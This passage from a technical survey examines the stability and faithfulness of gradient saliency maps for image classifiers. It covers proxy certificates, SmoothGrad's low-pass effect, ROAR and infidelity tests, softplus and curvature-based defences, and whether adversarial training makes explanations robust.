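where F is the fraction of the box in which agreement is that poor. The guarantee is strong if failures fill a sizeable part of the box and weak if they are rare. If F is 1%, a thousand queries will almost certainly find a failure. If F is one in a million, the same thousand queries have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, and the algorithm will most likely approve the box. The adaptive version can do better, but only if the agreement gets gradually worse near the failure and so gives the search something to follow.

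### Cheaper certificates for predictions

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) make a similar argument about certificates for predictions. They object less to the loss of accuracy than to running the model thousands of times for every input, when most inputs are not under attack. They replace most of this work with a test that takes little computation, called a proxy certificate. The simplest kind adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence is above a threshold.

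To set the threshold, the method runs the full randomized smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and selects the lowest threshold at which the fast test rarely approves an image that the full certificate could not certify. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs. At most 5% of future inputs will both pass the test and have their prediction changed by an attacker, even if the attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the radius for each input.

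The table shows their ImageNet results for ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the stricter limit that calibration on clean images must meet to keep false approvals below 5% under attack. These values are calculated here from the lemma on smoothed functions.

| Radius | Certified by randomized smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Measured false approvals | Limit during calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
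| 0.14 | 70% | 56% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 46% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 55% | 29% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 46% | none | none | 0.08% |

At a radius of 0.14, the proxy needs 51 runs of the model per image, including 50 to choose the label, whereas randomized smoothing needs 2,000. The last column shows why the proxy approves far fewer images as the radius grows. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 images the estimated error rate can't fall below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. That already exceeds the limit at a radius of 0.75, so the proxy rejects every image. Calibrating with 20,000 noisy copies per image takes more computation but avoids this problem. With that calibration, a vision transformer's proxy approved 39% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

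One can also run the full certificate only on the images that the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72% of images, using an average of 829 runs per image. That share is slightly higher than for randomized smoothing alone because it includes some false approvals.

### The one change an adversary would choose

The main objection to soft stability is that a high average doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case. An adversary searches for a combination of patches that changes the class instead of adding patches at random. Suppose all 150 sampled additions of up to four patches preserve the class. Then, with 90% confidence, at most 1.5% of the 19.2 million possible additions change it. That could still be about 290,000 additions, and an adversary needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial"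 and may not be enough when the stakes are high.

For very small radii, however, a worst-case guarantee is possible without smoothing. With 147 patches left to add, testing every single-patch addition takes 147 runs of the model, fewer than the 150 that SCA uses. Testing every addition of one or two patches takes 10,878 runs, about a tenth of what Cohen and colleagues used to certify one photograph. With the 64 larger patches of Xue and colleagues, the same test takes 1,176. These checks determine hard stability exactly, for the original model, at the radii that MuS can reach with λ = 1/2 or 1/4. Xue and colleagues used the single-patch check in some of their experiments. The checks soon become impractical as the number of combinations grows, and testing every addition of up to four of the larger patches takes about 213,000 runs. Heavy masking is therefore hardest to justify at the radii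 where it reduces accuracy least.

How much the objection matters depends on who chooses the change. An engineer who wants to know whether LIME or SHAP selects more self-sufficient features for a model faces no adversary, so the stability rate is more useful for the comparison than a certificate that is nearly always zero. But the random draws scatter patches across the image, whereas a person would more likely reveal the rest of an object or the area around it, so the rate may not match what that person would see. If a company selects the explanations it shows an auditor, the auditor should expect favourable ones and needs an exhaustive check or a hard certificate for the additions that matter.

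Trust regions suit someone who wants to reuse an explanation across ordinary variation in a modest number of features, where failures are unlikely to be confined to a tiny part of the box. They offer little protection if someone else can choose the input.

A proxy certificate holds up better against an adversary because it averages over inputs rather than perturbations. But the 5% limit assumes that the original, unperturbed inputs resemble the calibration images, and it can fail for a rare class even when it holds overall. An attacker who learns which kinds of image the proxy wrongly approves, and submits only those, can push the error rate well above 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for work where an operator can tolerate a known rate of mistakes, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

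## The view that smoothing buys stability by describing a different model

The approaches described so far treat a steadier explanation as a better one. Other researchers argue that smoothing steadies a saliency map by leaving out part of what the base model does. A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a smoothed score, which belongs to a different model from the one in use. Researchers disagree about whether the omitted part matters, and the results of faithfulness tests conflict.

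### Slow and fast dependences

Suppose a score depends on one pixel value x through f(x) = sin(kx), where a larger k makes the score oscillate faster as the pixel brightens. The gradient is k cos(kx), and its average over Gaussian noise is

E[k cos(k(x + ε))] = exp(−k²σ²/2) · k cos(kx).

This follows from expanding cos(kx + kε) into cos(kx)cos(kε) − sin(kx)sin(kε). The average of sin(kε) is zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(kε) is exp(−k²σ²/2). Smoothing therefore multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends only on k and σ. The table gives this factor at σ = 0.15.

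| k | Oscillations as the pixel goes from black to white | Share of the gradient that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 32% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1% |

Smoothing can reverse the order in which the gradient ranks the pixels. Take the score sin(2x₁) + sin(20x₂) at the point where both pixel values are 0. The raw gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 20 for the second, while the smoothed gradient is 1.91 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The smoothed ranking is wrong for changes of about 0.05, since raising the second pixel by 0.05 changes the score by 0.84 and raising the first by 0.05 changes it by 0.10.

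The opposite can also happen. If the score is sin(2x₁) + 0.01 sin(200x₂), both raw gradients are 2 at the origin, although changing the second pixel can never move the score by more than 0.02. The smoothed map correctly gives almost no weight to the second pixel.

When many pixels change together, the exponent contains the sum of their squared k values. A score that depends on 10,000 pixels with k = 0.2 each therefore loses as much of its gradient as a score that depends on one pixel with k = 20. Smoothing can hide the kind of dependence an attacker exploits, where the score varies slowly with each pixel but quickly when all the pixels change together.

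Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, describe the effect using derivatives at the original input. They expand the gradient M in a Taylor series and average each term over the noise. The odd powers of the noise average to zero, which for one pixel leaves

M̂(x) = M(x) + (σ²/2) M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁗(x) + …

For the sine, differentiating twice multiplies M by −k², so the series adds up to the exponential factor above. At k = 2 and σ = 0.15, the first correction, −4.5%, accounts for nearly all of the change. At k = 20, the terms grow to 17 times the raw gradient before they shrink, so the first few do not approximate the total.

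Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, because no term in the series represents smoothing. This doesn't follow, since the whole series adds up to the smoothed gradient. The series also fails for ReLU networks, which are linear in a small region around almost every input. All higher derivatives are zero there, so the series would give the raw gradient. SmoothGrad gives a different result because the noisy copies of the input fall in other linear regions.

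### Whether the speckle is noise

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle in raw maps consists of meaningless local fluctuations. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that it reflects the network's real reliance on sharp changes in its input. For data such as images, in which nearby pixels have similar values, their theorem links the fastest variations in the network's score, as pixel values change, to the finest speckle in its gradient map.

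To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation functions bend. Across ten random starts on each of three image datasets, sharper activations gave more speckled maps on average, so the network is at least one source of the speckle. The experiment doesn't show that the network needs these fast variations to classify images. They could be ripples like the one above, too small to change any predicted class.

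Mehrpanah and colleagues also define an "explanation gap", the difference in average spatial frequency between the raw map and the smoothed one. A large gap means smoothing removed a lot of fine detail. A small gap is less informative, because two maps can contain equally fine detail and still highlight different objects.

In a related position paper, *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour describe SmoothGrad as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. They call the smoothed model an "implicit surrogate" and point out that users typically don't know how accurate it is. A base model that was not trained on noisy images may classify them badly, in which case the SmoothGrad map explains a bad classifier. Users can check for this by averaging the class scores over the noisy copies SmoothGrad uses.

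### Stability when the training data change

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studies what smoothing gains and loses when the training data change. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data can classify equally well and still have very different saliency maps. This matters to scientists who use a network to learn about the world. For example, researchers have used saliency maps to find which parts of a retinal photograph relate to anaemia, and the answer should not depend on which patients were in the training set.

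Their theory compares two training sets of n examples that differ in only one. For each network, they measure the ℓ2 distance between its map and the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected difference between the two distances, for any pair of training sets and any input. For raw gradients, they prove an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1) and grows with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, the bound is multiplied by

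(A/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)),

where A depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps.

The exponent makes the improvement weaker than the factor of 1/σ that Ye and Farnia give in their summary. If βc = 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by only 29%. The factor is below 1 only when σ is larger than A, so the theorem guarantees no benefit from very light smoothing.

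Because the stability error is an absolute distance, it also falls when the maps simply get shorter. At σ = 0.15, smoothing reduces the gradient of A sin(20x) to 1% of its size for any A. It would therefore bring the maps of two networks with different values of A 99% closer together, but the maps would differ just as much relative to their length.

The cost of smoothing is the fidelity error, which is the expected ℓ2 distance between the smoothed and raw maps of the same network, for the worst training set and input. Ye and Farnia prove that it is at most

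Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. The quantity σ√m is the typical length of the noise. If the gradient can change by at most Λ per unit of distance, then averaging over copies about σ√m away can move it by at most about Λσ√m.

This argument requires a gradient that changes gradually, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. For a single ReLU unit with an input just above zero, the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is about 0.5, however small σ is. The formula is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that more smoothing must reduce fidelity. For example, a linear model loses no fidelity at any σ.

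The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes mainly from experiments. Measuring the stability error directly would require retraining a network every time one example changes, so Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. They used σ = 0.15 and 100 noisy copies. As σ grew, the two networks' maps became more similar, and each network's smoothed map differed more from its raw one.

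They also compared networks that differed in training recipe or architecture. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in either.

| Difference between the two networks | Structural similarity, raw → smoothed | Overlap of top pixels, raw → smoothed |
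|---|---|---|
| Training images (both ResNet-50) | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training recipe (both ResNet-50) | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and Swin-T) | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Architecture (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

The overlap is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on the length of the maps. For the networks with different training images, smoothing doubled it, but from a very low level. The overlap rose from 0.061 to 0.122, which means that the maps shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after. Two random selections would share about five. Even after smoothing, nearly four-fifths of the top pixels differ between two networks of the same design.

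Smoothing may make the two networks' maps more alike because the networks have learned the same slow dependences on the input but different fast ones, and smoothing removes the fast ones. The maps can also become more alike because they depend less on the network, as with the grid patterns that are perfectly stable but contain no information about the image.

Ye and Farnia state that their kind of stability does not imply robustness to adversarial changes in the input. They recommend choosing σ to suit the task. An engineer who wants to know why one network misclassified an image needs fidelity, because the cause may be a quirk of that network. A scientist looking for a pattern in the world needs stability, because a pattern that disappears when the training sample changes is unlikely to be real. But stability isn't enough for discovery, because if every hospital in a study marks its anaemia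 cases the same way, networks trained on different patients will all highlight the mark.

### Can smoothing make a map more faithful?

Fidelity compares a smoothed map with the raw map, so it counts any change as a loss. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, compare maps with the model's behaviour instead. If someone changes the input from x to x − I, a map Φ predicts that the score will fall by I·Φ, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its entry in the map. The infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction,

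E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

over a chosen distribution of changes I. They also define max-sensitivity, the furthest the map can move when the input moves by up to a given distance.

Since a map that never changes has perfect max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues ask whether smoothing can lower both measures. They prove that the infidelity of a smoothed map is at most

C₂/(1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the raw maps around the input. C₁ is small if the model responds to the changes I in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood. C₂ is small if the errors of the individual maps have different signs and cancel in the average. If C₁ is 0.01, smoothing provably helps whenever C₂ is below 0.8. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to about 0.71, but above 0.25 the limit becomes negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. The result therefore holds only for C₁ below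 0.25.

In their experiments, smoothing made neither measure worse. The last three rows of the table use gradients multiplied by the image.

| Test images | Max-sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

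Infidelity fell by more than half for plain gradients on MNIST but hardly changed on ImageNet. Which map has the lowest infidelity also depends on the distribution of the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues prove that if I changes one pixel at a time by an infinitesimal amount, the best map is the raw gradient. If I is Gaussian noise of scale σ, their general formula for the best map becomes the noise-weighted average of the score, which equals SmoothGrad at that σ.

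For the sine with k = 20, the raw gradient at x = 0 is 20 and the smoothed gradient is 0.22. If the pixel rises by 0.001, the score rises by 0.02, as the raw gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of only 0.0002. If the pixel rises by 0.15, the score rises by 0.14. The smoothed gradient predicts 0.03, which is too low, but the raw gradient predicts 3, which is impossible because the score never exceeds 1.

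Lower infidelity didn't make smoothed maps noticeably more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to classify pictures of birds and frogs by the animal and another to classify them by a printed caption. They asked 16 people to tell from the saliency maps which cue each network used. People were right 47% of the time with raw gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, a difference of one answer out of 32. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimized infidelity for changes to the left or right half of the picture. That map had an advantage because the animal and the caption were in different halves.

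They also compared the maps of a trained network with those of a copy whose final layer had random weights. The two sets of maps should differ, because the copy lacks what the final layer learned. Smoothing lowered the rank correlation between them from 0.17 to 0.10 when the maps kept their signs, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 when the maps used absolute values. Some of the stability of absolute-value maps may therefore come from image features that appear in the maps regardless of what the final layer learned.

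### The retraining test

Deletion tests of faithfulness, like the one Anani and colleagues ran on certified maps, can mislead because an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can confuse a network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with average values. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of deletions reached 64%, so most of the information was still there.

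Their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average value.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.

A better map should make accuracy fall more. Raw gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds. Ordinary SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies did worse than both a random ranking and a single raw gradient. VarGrad and the SmoothGrad variant that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random.

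This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluctuations are noise, because the best maps are the ones that include them. Squaring alone doesn't explain the result, since squared single gradients were only slightly better than random. But VarGrad is a strange standard of faithfulness. Seo and colleagues show that it depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the input. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its VarGrad map would be blank even though the weights explain the model completely.

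Keeping the signs of the gradients may also have hurt SmoothGrad's result. Hooker and colleagues define its map as a signed average, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient would rank near the bottom. People usually look at absolute values, and we can infer little about those from the signed result.

More fundamentally, the test measures how much information the pixels contain for a new network, which may use different features from the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can give the new network clues.

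Redundancy probably favours maps that highlight compact areas, because a network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues observed that the squared variant and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed more scattered pixels. The success of these two methods may therefore partly reflect where the removed pixels are, rather than how well the maps describe the original network.

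### Later evidence on the trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, averaging makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) presents the theorem of Yeh and colleagues alongside the same concern, that averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness. The results are compatible because the theorem requires the model to respond similarly throughout the neighbourhood, whereas the trade-off is most serious when it doesn't.

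The choice of faithfulness measure also matters for other ways of stabilizing maps. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, which uses statistical tests to remove unstable features from a map. MeTFA's maps scored slightly lower than the originals on traditional faithfulness measures for some methods, but much higher on "robust" versions of the same measures.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared SmoothGrad with five other methods on six ImageNet networks, using 50 noisy copies of each image and noise at 10% of the pixel range. SmoothGrad came last on every network in a test that reveals pixels in order of importance and records how fast the model's confidence rises. It outlined the object better than integrated gradients on every network, and its max-sensitivity was 5 to 17 times lower.

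Much of that stability depends on measuring the change in absolute terms. Myana and colleagues also report the change in the map divided by the map's length. On this measure, SmoothGrad was clearly more stable than integrated gradients on two networks, about equal on three and more than three times worse on ResNet-101. The study doesn't include raw gradients, so it can't show how much of SmoothGrad's poor ranking comes from smoothing.

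In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in a weather model. They asked which high-altitude winds over France influenced the model's rain forecast for Paris an hour ahead. Noise that raised the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre of the saliency map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. For a forecast five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. If each noisy map shows a compact area in a slightly different place, averaging the maps produces a blur that doesn't resemble any of them.

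They therefore combine the maps using optimal transport, which finds a typical shape by moving the highlighted areas towards one another. The resulting map was more stable than SmoothGrad and had the highest faithfulness score, but for the five-hour forecast the lead was only 0.762 to 0.757, well within the margin of error. For the one-hour forecast, SmoothGrad scored 0.809 and integrated gradients 0.810, so blurring the map barely lowered the score. A forecaster would still lose much of the detail about where the influential winds are.

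### What a gradient map should describe

The disagreement is about what an explanation should describe at a given input. If it should describe the model's response to very small changes, the raw gradient is correct by definition and smoothing distorts it. The speckle then reflects the model's real sensitivity to individual pixels. If an explanation should instead describe how the model behaves across a neighbourhood, the raw gradient is a poor summary, because it can reverse after a change to the input too small to see.

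*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that meaningful directions may emerge more clearly from local averages than from gradients at single points. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, because what the robust ones have in common is likely to be real. But smoothed maps could also agree because they all leave out the same fast dependences, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

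Anyone who holds the neighbourhood view also has to justify the choice of neighbourhood. At σ = 0.15, almost every noisy copy of a photograph is visibly grainy, so the average describes the model's behaviour on grainy images, which few users care about for their own sake. A user who wants to know how the model responds to ordinary variation, such as changes in lighting or viewpoint, would need to average over that variation instead.

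To measure infidelity, the user must specify which input changes matter, and this helps them choose between the raw gradient and SmoothGrad. The raw gradient is the better starting point for investigating an adversarial example, where the relevant changes are far smaller than the noise SmoothGrad adds. SmoothGrad is better for predicting the effect of changes as large and as random as that noise. Neither map reliably predicts the effect of deleting an object or covering a caption, which changes many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way.

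## The view that the model should be made smooth instead

SmoothGrad leaves the base model unchanged and explains a smoother one. Some researchers would rather change the model itself, so that its plain gradient map is stable without averaging. They think a map is unstable because the model's score curves too sharply as the input changes. There is good evidence for this view, but the problem is harder to fix, because the usual way to make a network's predictions robust does little to protect its maps from a deliberate attack.

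### How curvature moves a gradient map

All the images that get the same score as a given image form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. An attacker who wants to change the map but not the score moves along the surface, and the gradient changes direction only where the surface bends.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) prove that the gradient, scaled to length 1, changes by at most the sharpest curvature of the surface times the distance travelled along it. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so on a bend of radius 0.1, a move of 0.05 can turn the gradient by half a radian, or about 29 degrees. Two images that are close in a straight line can be far apart along a folded surface, so their maps can differ even more.

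The gradient's length can change too. In 2020, Wang and colleagues showed that a small move in the input changes the gradient, counting both length and direction, by at most about the length of the move times the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the matrix of second derivatives. That eigenvalue measures how sharply the score curves in its most curved direction.

Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit this curvature. They searched for a small perturbation that brings the map close to a chosen target while keeping all the network's outputs nearly constant. They gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the maps closely resembled their targets.

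### Rounding off the kinks

A ReLU network bends only at the kinks between its linear regions, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues round off these kinks by replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit,

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)).

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the slope of a softplus unit rises gradually, from 0.1 to 0.9 over a width of about 4.4/β. A smaller β makes the bend gentler, and the bound on how far the map can turn shrinks in proportion to β.

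This replacement is closely related to SmoothGrad. Adding noise to z and averaging the slope of a ReLU gives the probability that the noisy value is positive. For noise with a logistic distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus unit. A single softplus unit whose weights have length 1 therefore has the same gradient as a ReLU unit averaged over noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

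The exact match holds only for networks with one layer. The gradient of a single unit points along the unit's weights, so smoothing can rescale its map but never reorder the pixels. Rankings become unstable only when many units combine. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the two methods produced similar-looking maps. Both methods' maps were also more robust than unsmoothed maps when the attack targeted the smoothed explanation directly. The softplus version needs one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

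However, Dombrowski and colleagues used the softplus network only to compute explanations and kept the ReLU network for predictions. Their method therefore shares SmoothGrad's drawback of explaining a different model from the one in use. They left changes to the training process for future work.

### Training for a smooth surface

Wang and colleagues did change the training. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For a ReLU network they approximate this matrix by

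W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where W contains the gradients of the logits and p the class probabilities. The eigenvalue can then be found from a matrix with one row per class, which is 10 by 10 for CIFAR-10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072.

When the network is almost certain of one class, the middle factor in the approximation is close to zero, and so is the penalty. A confident network can therefore have a low penalty even if its logits still have sharp kinks.

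Wang and colleagues compared SSR with adversarial training, which repeatedly finds perturbations that increase the network's loss and trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. They also tested an earlier method that penalizes changes in integrated gradients. The table shows how well the maps for 500 CIFAR-10 images withstood an attack on their top-ranked pixels. Each map is the gradient multiplied by the image. The scores are areas under a curve across four attack strengths, not percentages.

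| Training and map | Cosine distance (lower is more stable) | Top-pixel score (higher is more stable) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Ordinary, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.75 | not reported |
| SSR, plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.68 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial, plain gradient | 0.55 | 0.43 | 82.9% |
| Integrated-gradients penalty, plain gradient | 0.12 | 1.55 | 49.5% |

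SSR made the plain map more stable on both measures. SmoothGrad on the ordinary network did worse than SSR on cosine distance but better on top pixels. Applying SmoothGrad to the SSR network improved the scores further, to 0.35 and 1.04, so averaging still helped after SSR training. The penalty on integrated gradients gave by far the most stable maps, but the network trained with it classified only half the images correctly.

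### Gradients that follow the decision boundary

A smoother model may also have more informative maps. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary everywhere, so it shows which change of input would reach the boundary soonest. In a ReLU network, the gradient may be perpendicular only to an extension of a local piece of the boundary, and the input would never reach that extension.

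*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, links this problem to stability. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance and the nearest boundary is a distance d away, the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λd. For a one-layer network smoothed with Gaussian noise, they prove that λ is at most proportional to 1/σ. They conclude that smoothing a score brings its map closer to the direction of the nearest boundary.

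Their experiments used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and approximated the nearest boundary with the closest adversarial example that several attacks found. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained adversarially against ℓ2 perturbations. Part of this drop may only reflect shorter gradients, which adversarial training encourages. The share of the map inside a box drawn around the object doesn't depend on gradient length, and it rose from 47% to 60%. SmoothGrad on the ordinary network reached 55%. But the box only marks where the object is, so a higher share doesn't establish that the map highlights the pixels the network used.

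### Gradients that look meaningful to people

Researchers had already noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks make sense to the human eye. Repeatedly changing an image in the direction that raises an ordinary network's score for "dog" produces a grainy version of the original, while doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces something that looks like a dog. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked whether randomized smoothing has the same effect.

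They took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images, averaged its logits over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and changed images by following the gradient of the average towards a target class. Each step used 20 noisy copies of the image, so its gradient was in effect a SmoothGrad map. The images came to resemble the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With σ = 0.25, features of the class appeared scattered across the image, while σ = 1 tended to produce a single object.

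The result suggests that meaningful gradients come with robustness in general, not just with adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found the converse as well, that training a classifier to have such gradients made it more robust to attack. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute meaningful gradients to robustness against changes that lead away from realistic images.

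Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye and did not test whether the maps were stable. Still, their setup shows one way to answer the objection that SmoothGrad explains the wrong model. If a developer deploys the averaged network, the averaging is part of the model, so the SmoothGrad map is that model's gradient.

### Do robust predictions bring robust explanations?

A stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable map, even for a model that no perturbation can fool. Suppose the winning class leads by

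1 + 0.001 sin(1000x₁) + 0.001 sin(1000x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are two pixel values. The lead never falls below 0.998, so no change to the image can alter the prediction. But at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.00157 the gradient lies entirely in the first pixel, and if the two values trade places it lies entirely in the second. A linear classifier has the opposite combination: its map never changes, but a tiny perturbation can flip the prediction of an input near the boundary.

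Levine and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They trained one copy normally and another adversarially, then perturbed the input images to change each network's plain gradient maps without changing the predicted class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of up to 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, which is large for a digit. Afterwards, the top quarter of pixels overlapped with the original top quarter by 57.3% for the normally trained network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 25% for two random quarters. The adversarially trained network's maps looked better, so a clean appearance is not evidence of stability.

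They then trained a network to protect the maps directly. At each step, they attacked the map of a training image and added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the original and attacked maps. The overlap rose above 80% under the same kind of attack, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This defence has no certificate, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

A more recent study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), is more favourable to adversarial training. It uses three datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). On each, it compares an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra block that blurs internal feature maps. The block applies a Gaussian filter to each map after the first layer or group of layers,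 recombines the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. This spreads values across neighbouring positions within one image and does not use noisy copies.

Adversarial training made the maps more similar in structure before and after adding random Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, and blurring helped further. Adversarial training also concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, but it worsened relative output stability (ROS). ROS is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Lower is better. The table gives results for plain gradients.

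| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring reversed most of the rise in ROS on two datasets and almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network still had the lowest, and therefore best, ROS on all three. Bhusal and colleagues read the higher ROS as a real loss of stability. A more harmless explanation is possible, because ROS divides by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes that change smaller. If the map's relative change fell by half and the change in the logits fell by two-thirds, ROS would rise by 50% even though the map had become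 more stable. ROS also divides each pixel's change by its original value, which penalizes maps with many values near zero, and adversarial training produces more such maps.

The blurred networks' plain gradient maps scored slightly better than the ordinary networks' on two datasets, and clearly better on ImageNette (0.19 against 0.13), in a test that removes the most relevant pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings. Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from the ordinary network, 3.08 with maps from an adversarially trained network and 3.14 when blurring was added. These ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, but they don't establish whether the trust was deserved. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was about ten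 percentage points more accurate.

The two studies differ most in how they changed the input. Levine and colleagues searched for the most damaging perturbation, while Bhusal and colleagues added random noise and report no attack aimed at the maps. An attack can act entirely in the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, whereas noise spreads over all directions. If all the curvature lay in one direction, noise would typically change the map of a 784-pixel digit only about 1/28 as much as an attack of the same length (28 is the square root of 784). A map can therefore be steady under noise and still be easy to manipulate. The studies also used different networks and measures, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

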